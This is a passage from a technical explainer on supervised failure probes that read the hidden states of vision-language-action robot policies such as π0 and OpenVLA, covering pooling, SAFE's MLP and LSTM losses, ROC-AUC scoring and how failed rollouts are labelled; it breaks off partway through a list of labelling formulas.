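# Supervised failure probes on the hidden states of vision-language-action models

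## Robot policies, rollouts and the idea of a failure probe

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the internet, and train it further on recordings of robots carrying out tasks. The resulting network is a generalist that can attempt different tasks depending on the instruction, such as closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth or putting a knife on a plate. VLAs often fail, however. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rates of recent VLAs at 80 to 90% on tasks they trained on and 30 to 60% on new ones. Some failures are harmless, as when the arm freezes, but in one example on SAFE's project page, a robot knocks over the tomato sauce, misses its grasp and then starts to move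 dangerously.

A supervised failure probe is a small classifier or recurrent network that takes the VLA's internal activations as input while the robot acts, and outputs a failure score that should be higher when failure is more likely. The probe does not change the VLA. "Supervised" means that the probe learns from past attempts labelled as successes or failures. SAFE, by Gu and colleagues, is one such probe.

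### From images to action chunks

In robotics, a policy is whatever chooses the robot's next action, and a VLA is one kind of policy. At each call, the VLA receives an observation made up of one or more camera images, the instruction and, in most models, the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. It returns an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions $A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$. The robot carries out the first $H'$ of these actions, and then the VLA computes a new chunk from fresh images.

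π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, predicts a chunk of 50 actions per call (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *π0*). Robots that take 20 actions a second execute 16 of them before the next call, so they call the model every 0.8 seconds. Robots that take 50 actions a second execute 25, so they call it every half second. The robot doesn't use new camera images between calls, so a probe gets new information only once per call, and its score updates every 0.5 to 0.8 seconds however fast the arm is moving.

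Five policies recur in the work on failure probes, and they differ mainly in how they produce actions:

- OpenVLA outputs a single action per call, as a string of tokens, the discrete units in which a language model normally produces text. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *OpenVLA*, represent an action as seven numbers and cut the range of each into 256 bins, with one token per bin.
- π0 uses flow matching: it starts from random numbers in the shape of a chunk and shifts them, in ten small steps, towards a plausible movement.
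- π0-FAST goes back to tokens but compresses the chunk first. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, apply the discrete cosine transform, familiar from JPEG images, and then merge frequent combinations into single tokens, which the network predicts one after another.
- π0.5 first outputs a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then a chunk for that subtask by flow matching, as Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe in *π0.5*.
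- GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, passes the output of a vision-language model to a second network that makes chunks of 16 actions by flow matching in four steps, according to Bjorck, Castañeda and colleagues (2025) in *GR00T N1*.

OpenVLA is the plainest case. Given one image and an instruction such as "put eggplant into pot", it outputs seven numbers that Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe as a change in the pose of the robot's hand. Flow matching needs a little more explanation. Let $\tau$ run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished chunk). At each step the network looks at the half-finished chunk $A^{\tau}$ and the observation $o$, outputs a direction $v$, and the chunk moves a little way along it:

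$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v(A^{\tau}, o), \qquad \delta = 0.1 \text{ in π0.}$$

### The hidden state

All five policies contain a transformer, the network design behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (patches of the image, pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds a correction to the vector it receives. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $z^{i+1} = z^i + f^i(z^i)$, where $z^i$ is the vector entering layer $i$ and $f^i(z^i)$ is the correction. The main network of π0 has 18 layers and represents each token with 2,048 numbers.

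The vectors between input and output are the model's internal activations. The hidden state, written $e_t$, summarizes them at one call, usually as a single vector that researchers obtain by averaging over tokens or picking one. The VLA already computes these activations to act, so reading them takes almost no extra time. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per call.

To choose a sensible movement, the network needs some representation of where the gripper and the pot are and what it has done so far, so there is reason to expect useful information in its activations. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered the pose of the robot's hand, the state of objects and the phase of the task from VLA activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, $\phi(z) = w^{\top}z + b$, which is a weighted sum of the activations with weights fitted so that the sum matches some known quantity. A failure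 probe is fitted in the same way to predict success or failure, often with a slightly larger network in place of the weighted sum. Failure may be harder to recover than the position of a gripper.

### Rollouts and their labels

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first observation to success or the time limit. To train a probe, researchers run the VLA many times, store the hidden state each time the model is called, and record how each rollout ended. SAFE labels a rollout $y = 1$ if the robot failed and $y = 0$ if it succeeded. This is a trajectory-level label, meaning that it applies to the whole rollout and does not show when things went wrong.

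Such labels are easy to get, because a simulator produces them automatically and a person watching a real robot needs only to record the outcome. However, a failed rollout may contain long stretches in which the robot did everything right, and the label marks those stretches as failure too.

### Three questions that one score can answer

"The probability of failure" can mean at least three things: the probability that a rollout will end in failure, that it is failing now, or that it is about to fail.

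Gu and colleagues describe a rollout in which π0-FAST handles a pot normally, drops it in the middle of the attempt and never completes the task. Suppose, for illustration, that the attempt lasts 40 calls and that the pot falls at call 20. The right answers then change as the rollout goes on:

| Moment | Will it end in failure? | Is it failing now? | Is it about to fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 5: the gripper approaches the pot | yes | no | no |
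| Call 18: the pot hangs loosely in the gripper | yes | no | yes |
| Call 25: the pot lies on the table, the arm carries on | yes | yes | no, the mistake is already made |

The trajectory-level label corresponds to the first column. It is "yes" at call 5, when nothing in the robot's behavior indicates the coming drop, so a probe that gives a high score at that point must be relying on something else, perhaps the general difficulty of the task. For the second column, someone has to find when the mistake happened. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this by hand for their test rollouts, marking the step at which each failure occurred and counting every later step as failing.

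The third column matters most to anyone who wants to step in before the damage. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the failure onset $t_{\text{fail}}$ as the point where the policy makes an obvious mistake, or where progress stalls so badly that someone needs to intervene. The detection time $t_{\text{det}}$ is the first moment the score reaches the alarm threshold, and a detection counts as early if $t_{\text{det}} \le t_{\text{fail}}$. An alarm at call 5 meets this condition just as well as one at call 18, so a detector that raised an alarm at the start of every rollout would count as detecting every failure early. Only its false alarms on successful rollouts would reveal the problem.

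The three answers sometimes agree. SAFE's project page includes a robot that is stuck in its initial position, so its rollout is failing from the first moment. The answers can also differ when a rollout succeeds. A robot that drops the pot, picks it up again and finishes the job was in trouble for a while, but its rollout counts as a success. Some failures have no single decisive moment, as when a robot repeatedly tries to grasp a carrot. For these, the onset is a judgement about when a human would have lost patience and taken over.

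Which question matters depends on what happens after the alarm. If the aim is to save time by aborting hopeless attempts, a correct forecast of the outcome is enough. Stopping an arm that has begun to thrash requires recognising trouble as it happens. Podolinsky and colleagues want to correct the robot before it makes a mistake, so even an accurate warning is of little use to them if it comes afterwards. In one of their demonstrations, the alarm comes while the gripper is still carrying a bowl towards the wrong compartment of a drainer. After a nudge to the left, the robot finishes the task.

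### Where the idea came from

Failure probes for VLAs draw on two earlier lines of work. One is the practice in robot learning of training a failure classifier on successes and failures of a particular task. Gu and colleagues cite several such systems from 2022 onwards, including Gokmen, Ho and Khansari's *Asking for Help* (2023), which predicts the failures of policies that learn by imitation. These systems typically need a separate classifier for each task. That is fine for a robot with one job, but users can give a VLA a new instruction at any time, and they would have to collect a new set of failures before each new use.

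The idea also comes from research on language models that state falsehoods with confidence. Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) is one of several papers that train a classifier on a language model's hidden states to tell true answers from false ones. VLAs are also transformers, and Gu and colleagues applied the method to them. The analogy is imperfect because a robot's failure develops over time and through contact with the world, while a completed answer is already true or false. Timing therefore matters more for robot probes than it did for the language-model ones.

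Many detectors are trained only on successful executions and treat any departure from them as a failure. Gu and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar task also departs from past successes. A detector trained only on a robot putting lids on pots may flag a failure when the robot presses a button, however well it does so. Novelty is a reasonable sign of failure for a robot with a fixed job, but a generalist robot routinely faces new tasks. SAFE instead trains the probe on both successes and failures from many tasks, in the hope that it learns what failures have in common across them.

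Two other kinds of detector already worked across tasks, but they are slow. One samples several action chunks for the same observation and measures how much they differ. Gu and colleagues found that generating ten samples instead of one makes π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST about 2.2 times slower. The other sends the camera images to a large vision-language model and asks it whether the robot is failing, which may also be too slow for a moving robot.

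### Scoring a detector with ROC-AUC

Most papers compare detectors by ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A detector that guesses at random has a ROC-AUC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%.

Each rollout produces a series of scores, and Gu and colleagues use the highest one because a single crossing of the threshold is enough to raise an alarm. For example, if two failures peak at 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes peak at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of a failure and a success. The failure at 0.9 scores higher than all three successes. The failure at 0.4 scores higher than two of them and lower than the success at 0.6. The failure therefore has the higher score in five of the six pairs, which gives an ROC-AUC of 83%.

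The name comes from a second way of computing the same number. A threshold of 0.7 catches one of the two failures and raises no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.5 catches no further failures and flags one of the three successes. A threshold of 0.35 catches both failures and still flags only one success. Plotting the share of failures caught against the share of successes flagged, for every possible threshold, gives a staircase, and the area under it is again five sixths.

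So ROC-AUC measures how well the scores rank rollouts, not how often the probe's verdicts are correct once a threshold is chosen. It also ignores timing. If the 0.9 comes only at the last call, long after the pot has hit the table, the ROC-AUC is still 83%. Podolinsky and colleagues make this criticism of much of the earlier work.

The figure also depends on whether one ranks whole rollouts or single moments. Bhardwaj and colleagues computed it both ways for each detector, ranking whole rollouts by their highest score. The recurrent version of SAFE reached 92% on rollouts and 85% on moments. The first figure measures how well the detector tells how a rollout ends, and the second measures how well it tells whether the rollout is failing now, so a paper that reports only one leaves the other unmeasured.

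### Seen tasks, unseen tasks and the test suites

A probe that works only on tasks whose failures it was trained on would be little better than a separate classifier for each task. Researchers therefore divide the tasks into seen and unseen. They train the probe on rollouts of the seen tasks, holding some out for testing, and use rollouts of the unseen tasks only for testing.

"Unseen" here means unseen by the probe. In SAFE's experiments on the LIBERO simulator, Gu and colleagues used VLAs that other teams had fine-tuned on LIBERO, so a task new to the probe may not be new to the robot. This is an easier test than the case used to argue for SAFE, in which the VLA itself is given an unfamiliar instruction. The experiments with a real arm are closer to that case, because Gu and colleagues set up 13 tasks of their own and did not fine-tune the policy on them.

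The split also allows a check on the complaint about detectors trained only on successes. Gu and colleagues' comparison cannot settle it, because they retrained the leading novelty detectors on failures as well, but Bhardwaj and colleagues kept the success-only training. With π0.5 on six simulated tasks, a novelty detector called logpZO scored 90% when trained on all six tasks and 63% on tasks left out of its training. The simpler, non-recurrent version of SAFE, using the same activations, went from 93% to 90%. This is good evidence for the complaint about novelty detectors, but not about every detector trained without failures. One that measures uncertainty in the policy's actions still scored 84% on the unseen tasks.

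Most of the evidence comes from a handful of test suites:

- LIBERO-10 has ten long household-style tasks in simulation, and Gu and colleagues hold out three of them at random.
- SimplerEnv recreates in simulation the scenes of two well-known collections of real robot data. SAFE's experiments use four tasks on each of two robots, with one of the four held out.
- LIBERO-Occ is a variant of LIBERO that Podolinsky and colleagues added because π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, a later version of NVIDIA's model, succeed too often on the original to supply enough failures.
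- LIBERO-X, another variant, gives them 218 tasks, enough to hold out single tasks, new combinations of familiar elements, or an entire skill such as stacking.

LIBERO-10 has 50 rollouts per task, so three held-out tasks give 150 rollouts. π0 succeeds in 85% of its attempts on this suite, so on average only about 22 of the 150 are failures that can be used to estimate how well a probe detects failures on unseen tasks. Gu and colleagues average over three random choices of held-out tasks, which helps somewhat, but a gap of two or three points between two detectors on this suite is still weak evidence that one is better.

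## What the probe reads and how it computes a failure score

A VLA computes hundreds of vectors at every call, but a failure probe takes one fixed-length input. Pooling reduces these vectors to one before the probe runs, so the probe cannot recover any information that pooling discards.

### Pooling the hidden states

SAFE takes its vectors from the final layer of the VLA, just before the VLA converts them into an output. For OpenVLA and π0-FAST, that output is a probability for each possible next token. For π0, it is the direction $v$ in which the unfinished action chunk should move.

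The number of vectors per call depends on the policy. OpenVLA generates seven tokens per action, so each call yields seven vectors of 4,096 numbers. π0-FAST yields one vector per token of the compressed chunk, and the number of tokens varies from call to call. π0 yields one vector for every action in the chunk at every flow-matching step, or 500 vectors for a chunk of 50 actions and ten steps.

Gu and colleagues consider four ways of reducing the vectors $E_1, \dots, E_n$ to a single vector $e$:

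- First keeps only $E_1$.
- Last keeps only $E_n$.
- Mean takes the average, $e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} E_i$.
- First&Last joins $E_1$ and $E_n$ end to end, which doubles the length.

For the three vectors (0.2, 1.0), (0.4, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.4), First gives (0.2, 1.0), Last gives (0.9, 0.4), Mean gives (0.5, 0.5) and First&Last gives (0.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.4).

The choice affects what information the probe receives. In OpenVLA, the first of the seven vectors produces the hand's movement along one axis, and the last produces the gripper command. With π0, Gu and colleagues choose one rule for the actions in the chunk and another for the flow-matching steps, which lead from random numbers to a nearly finished chunk. In the chunk, the first vector belongs to the action the robot is about to carry out, and the last belongs to an action it normally never carries out because a new chunk replaces it first.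 The last vector may still indicate where the planned movement leads.

Gu and colleagues train a probe with each pooling rule and keep the one with the highest ROC-AUC on held-out rollouts of the seen tasks. The same search tunes the learning rate and the strength of a penalty on large weights, and covers 36 combinations for OpenVLA and 192 for π0 in SimplerEnv. Because the pooling rule is chosen by tuning, it is weak evidence about where in the VLA the information on failure is located. The search also slightly inflates SAFE's results on seen tasks, though not on unseen tasks, because the same seen-task rollouts are used to choose the settings and to report the result. For the real arm, Gu and colleagues skip the search over pooling rules and use the mean of the vectors after the network's last normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size.

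In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) average more heavily. For OpenVLA, they average over the network's layers as well as the seven action numbers. For π0 and π0.5, they use only the last flow-matching step. They then average over blocks of $w$ consecutive time steps, because neighbouring time steps are largely redundant. This reduces a rollout of $T$ time steps to $\lceil T/w \rceil$ inputs, but the score updates less often.

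### The input of VLA-TuG

VLA-TuG, the probe that Podolinsky and colleagues built, takes its input from the backbone, the vision-language part of the network that processes the images and the instruction. At one layer (layer 18 in π0.5 and layer 16 in GR00T-N1.7) they average the token vectors of the scene camera, the wrist camera and the instruction separately. Each average has 2,048 numbers, and they join the three end to end:

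$$e_t = [\,\bar z_{\text{scene}},\; \bar z_{\text{wrist}},\; \bar z_{\text{text}}\,] \in \mathbb{R}^{6144}.$$

An image usually produces far more tokens than a short instruction, so the image would dominate a single average over all tokens. Separate averages also keep the two camera views apart, which might help when an object slips in view of the wrist camera but the scene camera barely shows it. Averaging loses some information about position, since the vector for the patch containing the pot counts the same wherever the patch lies. Some can remain, because a transformer also encodes each token's position in its vector.

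VLA-TuG takes its input from GR00T's backbone, which finishes running before a second network generates the actions, so that input does not depend on the random numbers that the action chunk starts from. SAFE's input from π0 does depend on them, so SAFE could give two slightly different scores if π0 received identical images twice.

Papers that compare their own detector with SAFE do not always give SAFE its original input. Podolinsky and colleagues reimplemented both versions of SAFE from its public code but gave them the same 6,144 numbers as VLA-TuG. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, retrained SAFE on OpenVLA with the First rule. These versions share SAFE's network and loss. Giving every detector the same vector allows a fair comparison of the detectors, but it cannot show whether SAFE would have done better with the pooling that its own search would have picked.

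### Logistic regression

The simplest probe in use is logistic regression. It is a linear probe with one more step, which squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\ell_t = b + w^{\top}\tilde e_t, \qquad s_t = \sigma(\ell_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell_t}}.$$

The tilde marks a standardized hidden state. Researchers standardize it by subtracting each number's average over the training data and dividing by that number's standard deviation, which puts all the inputs on the same scale. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns a weighted sum of 0 into a score of 0.5, a sum of 2 into 0.88 and a sum of −2 into 0.12.

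*FailPatch* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 83% for a simple logistic regression probe on hidden states from the part of a VLA that generates actions. The probe had to distinguish moments before the failure onset from later moments in the same failed rollouts. Because the failing moments always come later in a rollout than the normal ones, some of the probe's performance could come from activations that drift over time regardless of failure.

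Zhu and colleagues use logistic regression as their main detector. Its input is 53 numbers: a compressed running average of OpenVLA's hidden states, summary statistics of the robot's commands, and a code for the kind of disturbance in the scene. The attraction of a linear probe is that one can take its score apart exactly. Between steps $u$ and $v$ of the same rollout, the weighted sum changes by

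$$\ell_v - \ell_u = \sum_j w_j\,(\tilde x_{v,j} - \tilde x_{u,j}),$$

where $\tilde x_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th standardized input at step $t$. An engineer who sees the score jump can compute how much of the jump came from the gripper opening and closing repeatedly, for example, and how much from the hidden states. With a neural network there is no such exact split.

Logistic regression on only the current hidden state has no memory of earlier steps. An empty gripper hovering over the table is normal at the start of a pick-up task but a bad sign once the robot should be holding something. If the VLA's hidden state is the same in both cases, the probe gives both the same score. A running average, like the one in VLA-Scope, is one way to take earlier steps into account. SAFE's two networks do so in other ways.

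### SAFE-MLP: a sum over steps

SAFE-MLP replaces the weighted sum with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), in this case a network of two layers. The first layer computes 256 different weighted sums of the hidden state and passes each through a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$. The second layer takes a weighted sum of the 256 results:

$$g(e) = w_2^{\top}\,\phi(W_1 e + b_1) + b_2.$$

The nonlinear function lets the network respond to combinations of features. For example, a closed gripper and the absence of an object between the fingers may each be harmless alone, but together they suggest a missed grasp.

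The MLP processes each step on its own and produces an output $p_t = \sigma(g(e_t))$ between 0 and 1. The failure score is the sum of all the outputs so far,

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} p_\tau,$$

so after $t$ steps it lies between 0 and $t$.

For training, Gu and colleagues compare the score with a target at every step. In a failed rollout the target at step $t$ is $t$, the upper limit of the score, and in a successful rollout it is 0. The loss adds up the distances from the target over all steps of all training rollouts:

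$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_{i,t}) + (1-y_i)\sum_t s_{i,t} \Big].$$

The first term applies only to failed rollouts and the second only to successful ones. Suppose the MLP outputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in a three-step rollout.

| Step $t$ | Output $p_t$ | Score $s_t$ (distance from the target if the rollout succeeded) | $t - s_t$ (distance if it failed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
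| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Total | | 1.6 | 4.4 |

The rollout adds 4.4 to the loss if it failed and 1.6 if it succeeded. Training changes the weights to reduce the total loss, which raises the outputs in failed rollouts and lowers them in successful ones.

The formula has a consequence that is easier to see in terms of the separate outputs. The first output is part of every score in the rollout, the second is part of every score but the first, and the last is part of only one. For a rollout of $T$ steps,

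$$\sum_t s_t = \sum_{\tau}(T-\tau+1)\,p_\tau, \qquad \sum_t (t-s_t) = \sum_{\tau}(T-\tau+1)(1-p_\tau).$$

In the example, the weights are 3, 2 and 1, which gives 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.6. In a rollout of 40 steps, the first output counts 40 times as much as the last. The loss therefore rewards a high output most at the start of a failed rollout, when usually nothing has gone wrong yet. A probe gains much more under this loss by guessing the outcome from the opening scene than by recognising a dropped pot at step 35.

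Because every output is greater than zero, the summed score can never fall. If a robot fumbles, recovers and finishes the task, the outputs might be 0.1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. A memoryless probe with the same outputs would be back at 0.1 by the fourth step. SAFE-MLP's score would be 0.1, 0.9, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8, reaching its highest value after the robot has recovered. A summed score can at best level off, and Gu and colleagues show it doing so after the task is complete in two successful rollouts on the real arm.

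Summing the probe's outputs makes the score less sensitive to brief anomalies in the hidden states than to lasting ones, because each step adds at most 1. However, the score also grows with the length of the rollout, even when the outputs stay low.

### SAFE-LSTM: a learned memory

SAFE-LSTM uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network. It carries a memory of 256 numbers, called its recurrent state, from one policy step to the next. This state is separate from the VLA's hidden state. Unlike SAFE-MLP, which can only add to its total, the LSTM can also erase what it has stored, and training determines what it stores and for how long.

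When a new hidden state arrives, the LSTM computes three fractions between 0 and 1 for each number in its memory. The first, $f_t$, sets how much of the old value to keep. The second, $i_t$, sets how much of a new value $\hat c_t$ to add, and the third, $o_t$, sets how much of the result to pass on:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \hat c_t, \qquad u_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The sign $\odot$ means multiplication done separately for each of the 256 numbers, and $\tanh$ maps a number into the range from −1 to 1. The LSTM computes the three fractions and the new values from the current hidden state $e_t$ and its own previous output $u_{t-1}$, using a separate set of weights for each of the four.

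Suppose that, after training, one of the 256 numbers tracks whether the robot has picked up the pot. It starts near 0, jumps when the gripper closes on the pot, and then stays high because its $f_t$ is close to 1. The probe can then give an empty gripper a high failure score if this number is high and a low score if it is still near 0. A probe without memory would have to give both moments the same score if they looked the same. Nobody assigns these meanings to the numbers, however, and training may well produce numbers that are harder to interpret.

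A last weighted sum turns the output into a score, $s_t = \sigma(w^{\top}u_t + b)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and can fall as well as rise. Gu and colleagues train the LSTM with the binary cross-entropy,

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = -\sum_i \sum_t \Big[\, y_i \log s_{i,t} + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_{i,t}) \Big].$$

The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, without which minimising the loss would train the probe to predict the wrong outcome. If the LSTM's scores in a rollout of three steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the rollout adds 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 4.0 to the loss if it failed, and 0.11 + 0.22 + 2.30 = 2.6 if it succeeded. The LSTM's loss weights all steps equally, whereas SAFE-MLP's weights early steps heavily.

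The two losses also treat uncertain cases differently. If the same situation occurs in ten training rollouts and three of them end in failure, SAFE-LSTM's average cross-entropy is $-0.3\log s - 0.7\log(1-s)$, which is smallest at $s = 0.3$, the actual share of failures. SAFE-MLP's average distance for that step is $0.3(1-p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which is smallest at $p = 0$. If six of the ten rollouts had failed, the best output would have been 1. In effect, SAFE-MLP's loss trains it to output 0 or 1 at each step, and the sum then counts the 1s, while SAFE-LSTM's loss trains it to output a probability.

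That probability usually overstates the actual chance of failure, because Gu and colleagues weight the two kinds of rollout differently. Successes usually outnumber failures, so without a correction a probe could keep its loss low by giving every rollout a low score. To prevent this, they multiply the loss on each kind of rollout by the inverse of its frequency. π0 fails in about 15% of its attempts on LIBERO-10, so each failure there counts nearly six times as much as a success. The LSTM then learns the probability of failure as if half of all rollouts failed. A score of 0.5 means that the evidence so far favors neither outcome, which for π0 on this suite corresponds to a chance of failure of about 15%.

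Both losses label every step with the rollout's final outcome, so they train the probe to predict how the rollout will end. Park and colleagues also use a one-layer LSTM, but train it with a loss that doesn't treat every step of a failed rollout as a failure.

SAFE has gained little on average from using a learned memory instead of a running total. Across the simulated suites, SAFE-LSTM, which has the learned memory, reaches a ROC-AUC of 77% on unseen tasks, and SAFE-MLP, which uses the running total, reaches 78%.

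### The network of VLA-TuG

Like SAFE-LSTM, VLA-TuG is built on a one-layer LSTM with 256 units. Podolinsky and colleagues add three heads, which are small networks with one hidden layer of 64 units each. The first head computes the failure score, $s_t = \sigma(g_s(u_t))$, which can rise or fall, as SAFE-LSTM's can. The second predicts the type of failure.

The third head is there only to shape the memory during training. Google's Gemini model watched the training videos and described each stretch of three seconds in a few words, such as "reaching for mug". Podolinsky and colleagues turned these phrases into vectors with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. They then trained the third head so that its output lies closer to the vector of the current phrase than to those of the other phrases. The idea is that a memory which follows what the robot is doing should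 also be a better basis for judging whether it is going wrong. The full loss is the sum of one term for each head,

$$L = L_{\text{score}} + L_{\text{mode}} + L_{\text{CLIP}},$$

where $L_{\text{score}}$ is again a weighted binary cross-entropy. CLIP itself does not run when the robot is at work.

The extra heads did not help detection. Podolinsky and colleagues measure detection by the area under the curve of early detection rate against false-positive rate, up to a false-positive rate of 40%. On unseen tasks, a version with only the score head did better than the full network in four of five simulated settings. For GR00T on LIBERO-10, for example, it scored 55% and the full network scored 47%. Most of the differences are smaller than the variation between task splits, so the extra heads probably do no real harm either. But the plain LSTM appears to be enough for someone who wants only an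 alarm. Without the extra heads, VLA-TuG differs from SAFE-LSTM mostly in its input and the labels on its training steps.

### Why the probes have only one or two layers

Gu and colleagues use only one or two layers in both versions of SAFE to avoid overfitting and help the probe work on unseen tasks. Overfitting means learning accidental features of the training rollouts. For example, if most training failures happened to involve a red bowl, a flexible network could learn to give high failure scores to rollouts with red bowls.

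Failure probes often have few labels to train on. On LIBERO-10, SAFE trains on 60% of the 50 rollouts from each of seven tasks, or 210 rollouts with one label each. Each rollout contains many steps, but they resemble one another and share a label, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent examples. If steps from the same rollout appear in both the training and test data, they can also make the test results unreliable. *FailPatch* therefore puts all the steps of a rollout in either the training data or the test data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, does the same with the hidden states from each chain of reasoning.

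Against 210 labels, even a shallow probe is large. The first layer of SAFE-MLP needs a weight for each pairing of an input number with one of its 256 units. With OpenVLA's 4,096 numbers that is about a million weights, roughly 5,000 for each label. VLA-TuG has 6.6 million parameters, and nearly all of them are in the LSTM, whose four sets of weights each connect 6,144 inputs and 256 previous outputs to 256 numbers:

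$$4 \times 256 \times (6144 + 256) \approx 6.55 \text{ million}.$$

The logistic regression in VLA-Scope, by contrast, has 54 parameters, because Zhu and colleagues first compress a vector of 4,096 numbers to 32.

Limiting a probe's depth restricts the kinds of pattern it can learn, but the probe can still be large relative to its data because the width of the input largely determines the number of weights. Much of the protection against overfitting therefore has to come from other methods. Gu and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, $\lambda \sum_j w_j^2$, so that a large weight lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Podolinsky and colleagues stop training when the loss on a separate validation set has not improved for 15 passes through the data.

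Researchers who probe language models often have another reason to keep the probe simple. A powerful probe might compute the answer itself from raw information in the activations, in which case its success would show little about what the model represents. The study of reasoning chains uses linear probes for this reason. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) does too, fitting a linear probe to 2,048 activations of a language-model agent to test whether information about the outcome can be recovered directly from them.

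This matters for the claim by Gu and colleagues that VLAs have high-level knowledge of their own success and failure, though it hardly matters for a robot alarm, since the operator doesn't care which network detected the failure. An LSTM could learn to detect a stuck arm from a hidden state that has barely changed for ten steps, even if nothing in the VLA represents being stuck. A good result from SAFE-LSTM is therefore weaker evidence for the claim than an equally good result from logistic regression on a single hidden state.

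### What it costs to run a probe

Gu and colleagues report that SAFE takes less than 1% of the time that π0 or π0-FAST needs for a call. Podolinsky and colleagues timed several detectors on one machine, giving those that use hidden states the same 6,144 numbers as input. They measured how long each detector took to turn one new policy step into a score, on an RTX 4090 GPU and on four CPU threads.

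| Detector | Memory | Time on GPU | Time on CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 6.3 MB | 0.034 ms | 0.032 ms |
| SAFE-LSTM | 26.2 MB | 0.066 ms | 0.86 ms |
| VLA-TuG | 26.5 MB | 0.12 ms | 0.94 ms |
| Nearest neighbours | 3,056 MB | 13.2 ms | 369 ms |
| STAC | none | 21.3 ms | not given |

The detectors in the last two rows do not train a network. The nearest-neighbour method stores the hidden states of all training steps and checks whether a new one lies closer to those from failed rollouts or to those from successful ones. Its memory and running time grow with every rollout added to the training data. STAC samples ten action chunks per call, which makes it one of the slow detectors.

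A call to GR00T takes 54 ms on the same card, so VLA-TuG adds about 0.2% to that time. In the LIBERO-X simulations the robot carries out eight actions per call at 20 actions a second, which leaves 400 ms between calls. On the real arm the interval is 120 ms. All three probes run easily within either interval, even without a graphics card. The nearest-neighbour method on a CPU takes almost the whole 400 ms and would be far too slow for the real arm.

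The differences in speed between the probes have no practical importance. SAFE-MLP is more than three times as fast as VLA-TuG on the GPU, but both must wait for the next call to the VLA before they have anything new to process. The score is ready before the robot starts executing the new chunk, which matters because a monitor can then hold back the actions the VLA has just produced.

Training is also fast. Gu and colleagues report that one SAFE model typically takes less than a minute. In the tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, VLA-TuG trained in 6.8 seconds, SAFE-LSTM in 43.5 and SAFE-MLP in 114.5. VLA-TuG and SAFE-LSTM are nearly the same size, so the difference between their times is probably due largely to their stopping rules. VLA-TuG stops after 15 passes without improvement and runs for at most 100, while the retrained SAFE models stop after 50 without improvement and run for at most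 1,000. At these speeds, a team can retrain the probe whenever it updates the VLA, if it has new labelled rollouts to train on. The team also needs access to the VLA's activations, so it cannot use this method on a model available only through a service that returns actions.

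## Labelling failed rollouts: which moments count as failure

SAFE labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure, even though the robot is acting correctly in many of those steps. Park and colleagues call this label noise. In their example, a robot told to put a carrot in a bowl grasps the carrot properly and fails only when placing it, but the grasp still enters the training data as a failure.

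SAFE labels every step of a failed rollout as failure, including the steps before anything goes wrong. On LIBERO-10, the failure onset comes on average 40% of the way through OpenVLA's failed rollouts and 48% of the way through π0's, so almost half of the steps labelled as failure come before any mistake. The hidden states before and after the mistake also differ. When Gu and colleagues plotted the hidden states of π0-FAST in two dimensions, the rollout with the dropped pot began outside the region where failing rollouts gather and entered it only when things went wrong.

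The labels correctly forecast the outcome of the rollout, but they are wrong if read as saying whether the robot is failing at that moment. Even as a forecaster, a probe trained on so few rollouts is still prone to overfitting to accidental features of the opening scenes.

### Four labelling rules

Podolinsky and colleagues compared four ways of labelling the steps of a failed rollout, using the VLA-TuG network each time. Here $y_t$ is the label of step $t$, $t_{\text{fail}}$ is the failure onset, $w$ is the length of a window before it, and $\varnothing$ means that the step does not count in the loss:

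$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Trajectory:}\quad & y_t = 1 \text{ for all } t \\
\text{Post-onset:}\quad & y_t = 1 \text{ for } t \ge t_{\text{fail}} - w, \quad 0 \text{ before} \\
\text{Onset:}\quad & y_t = 1 \text{ for } t_{\text{fail}} - w \le t \le t_{\text{fail}}, \quad 0 \text{ before}, \quad \varnothing \text{ after} \\
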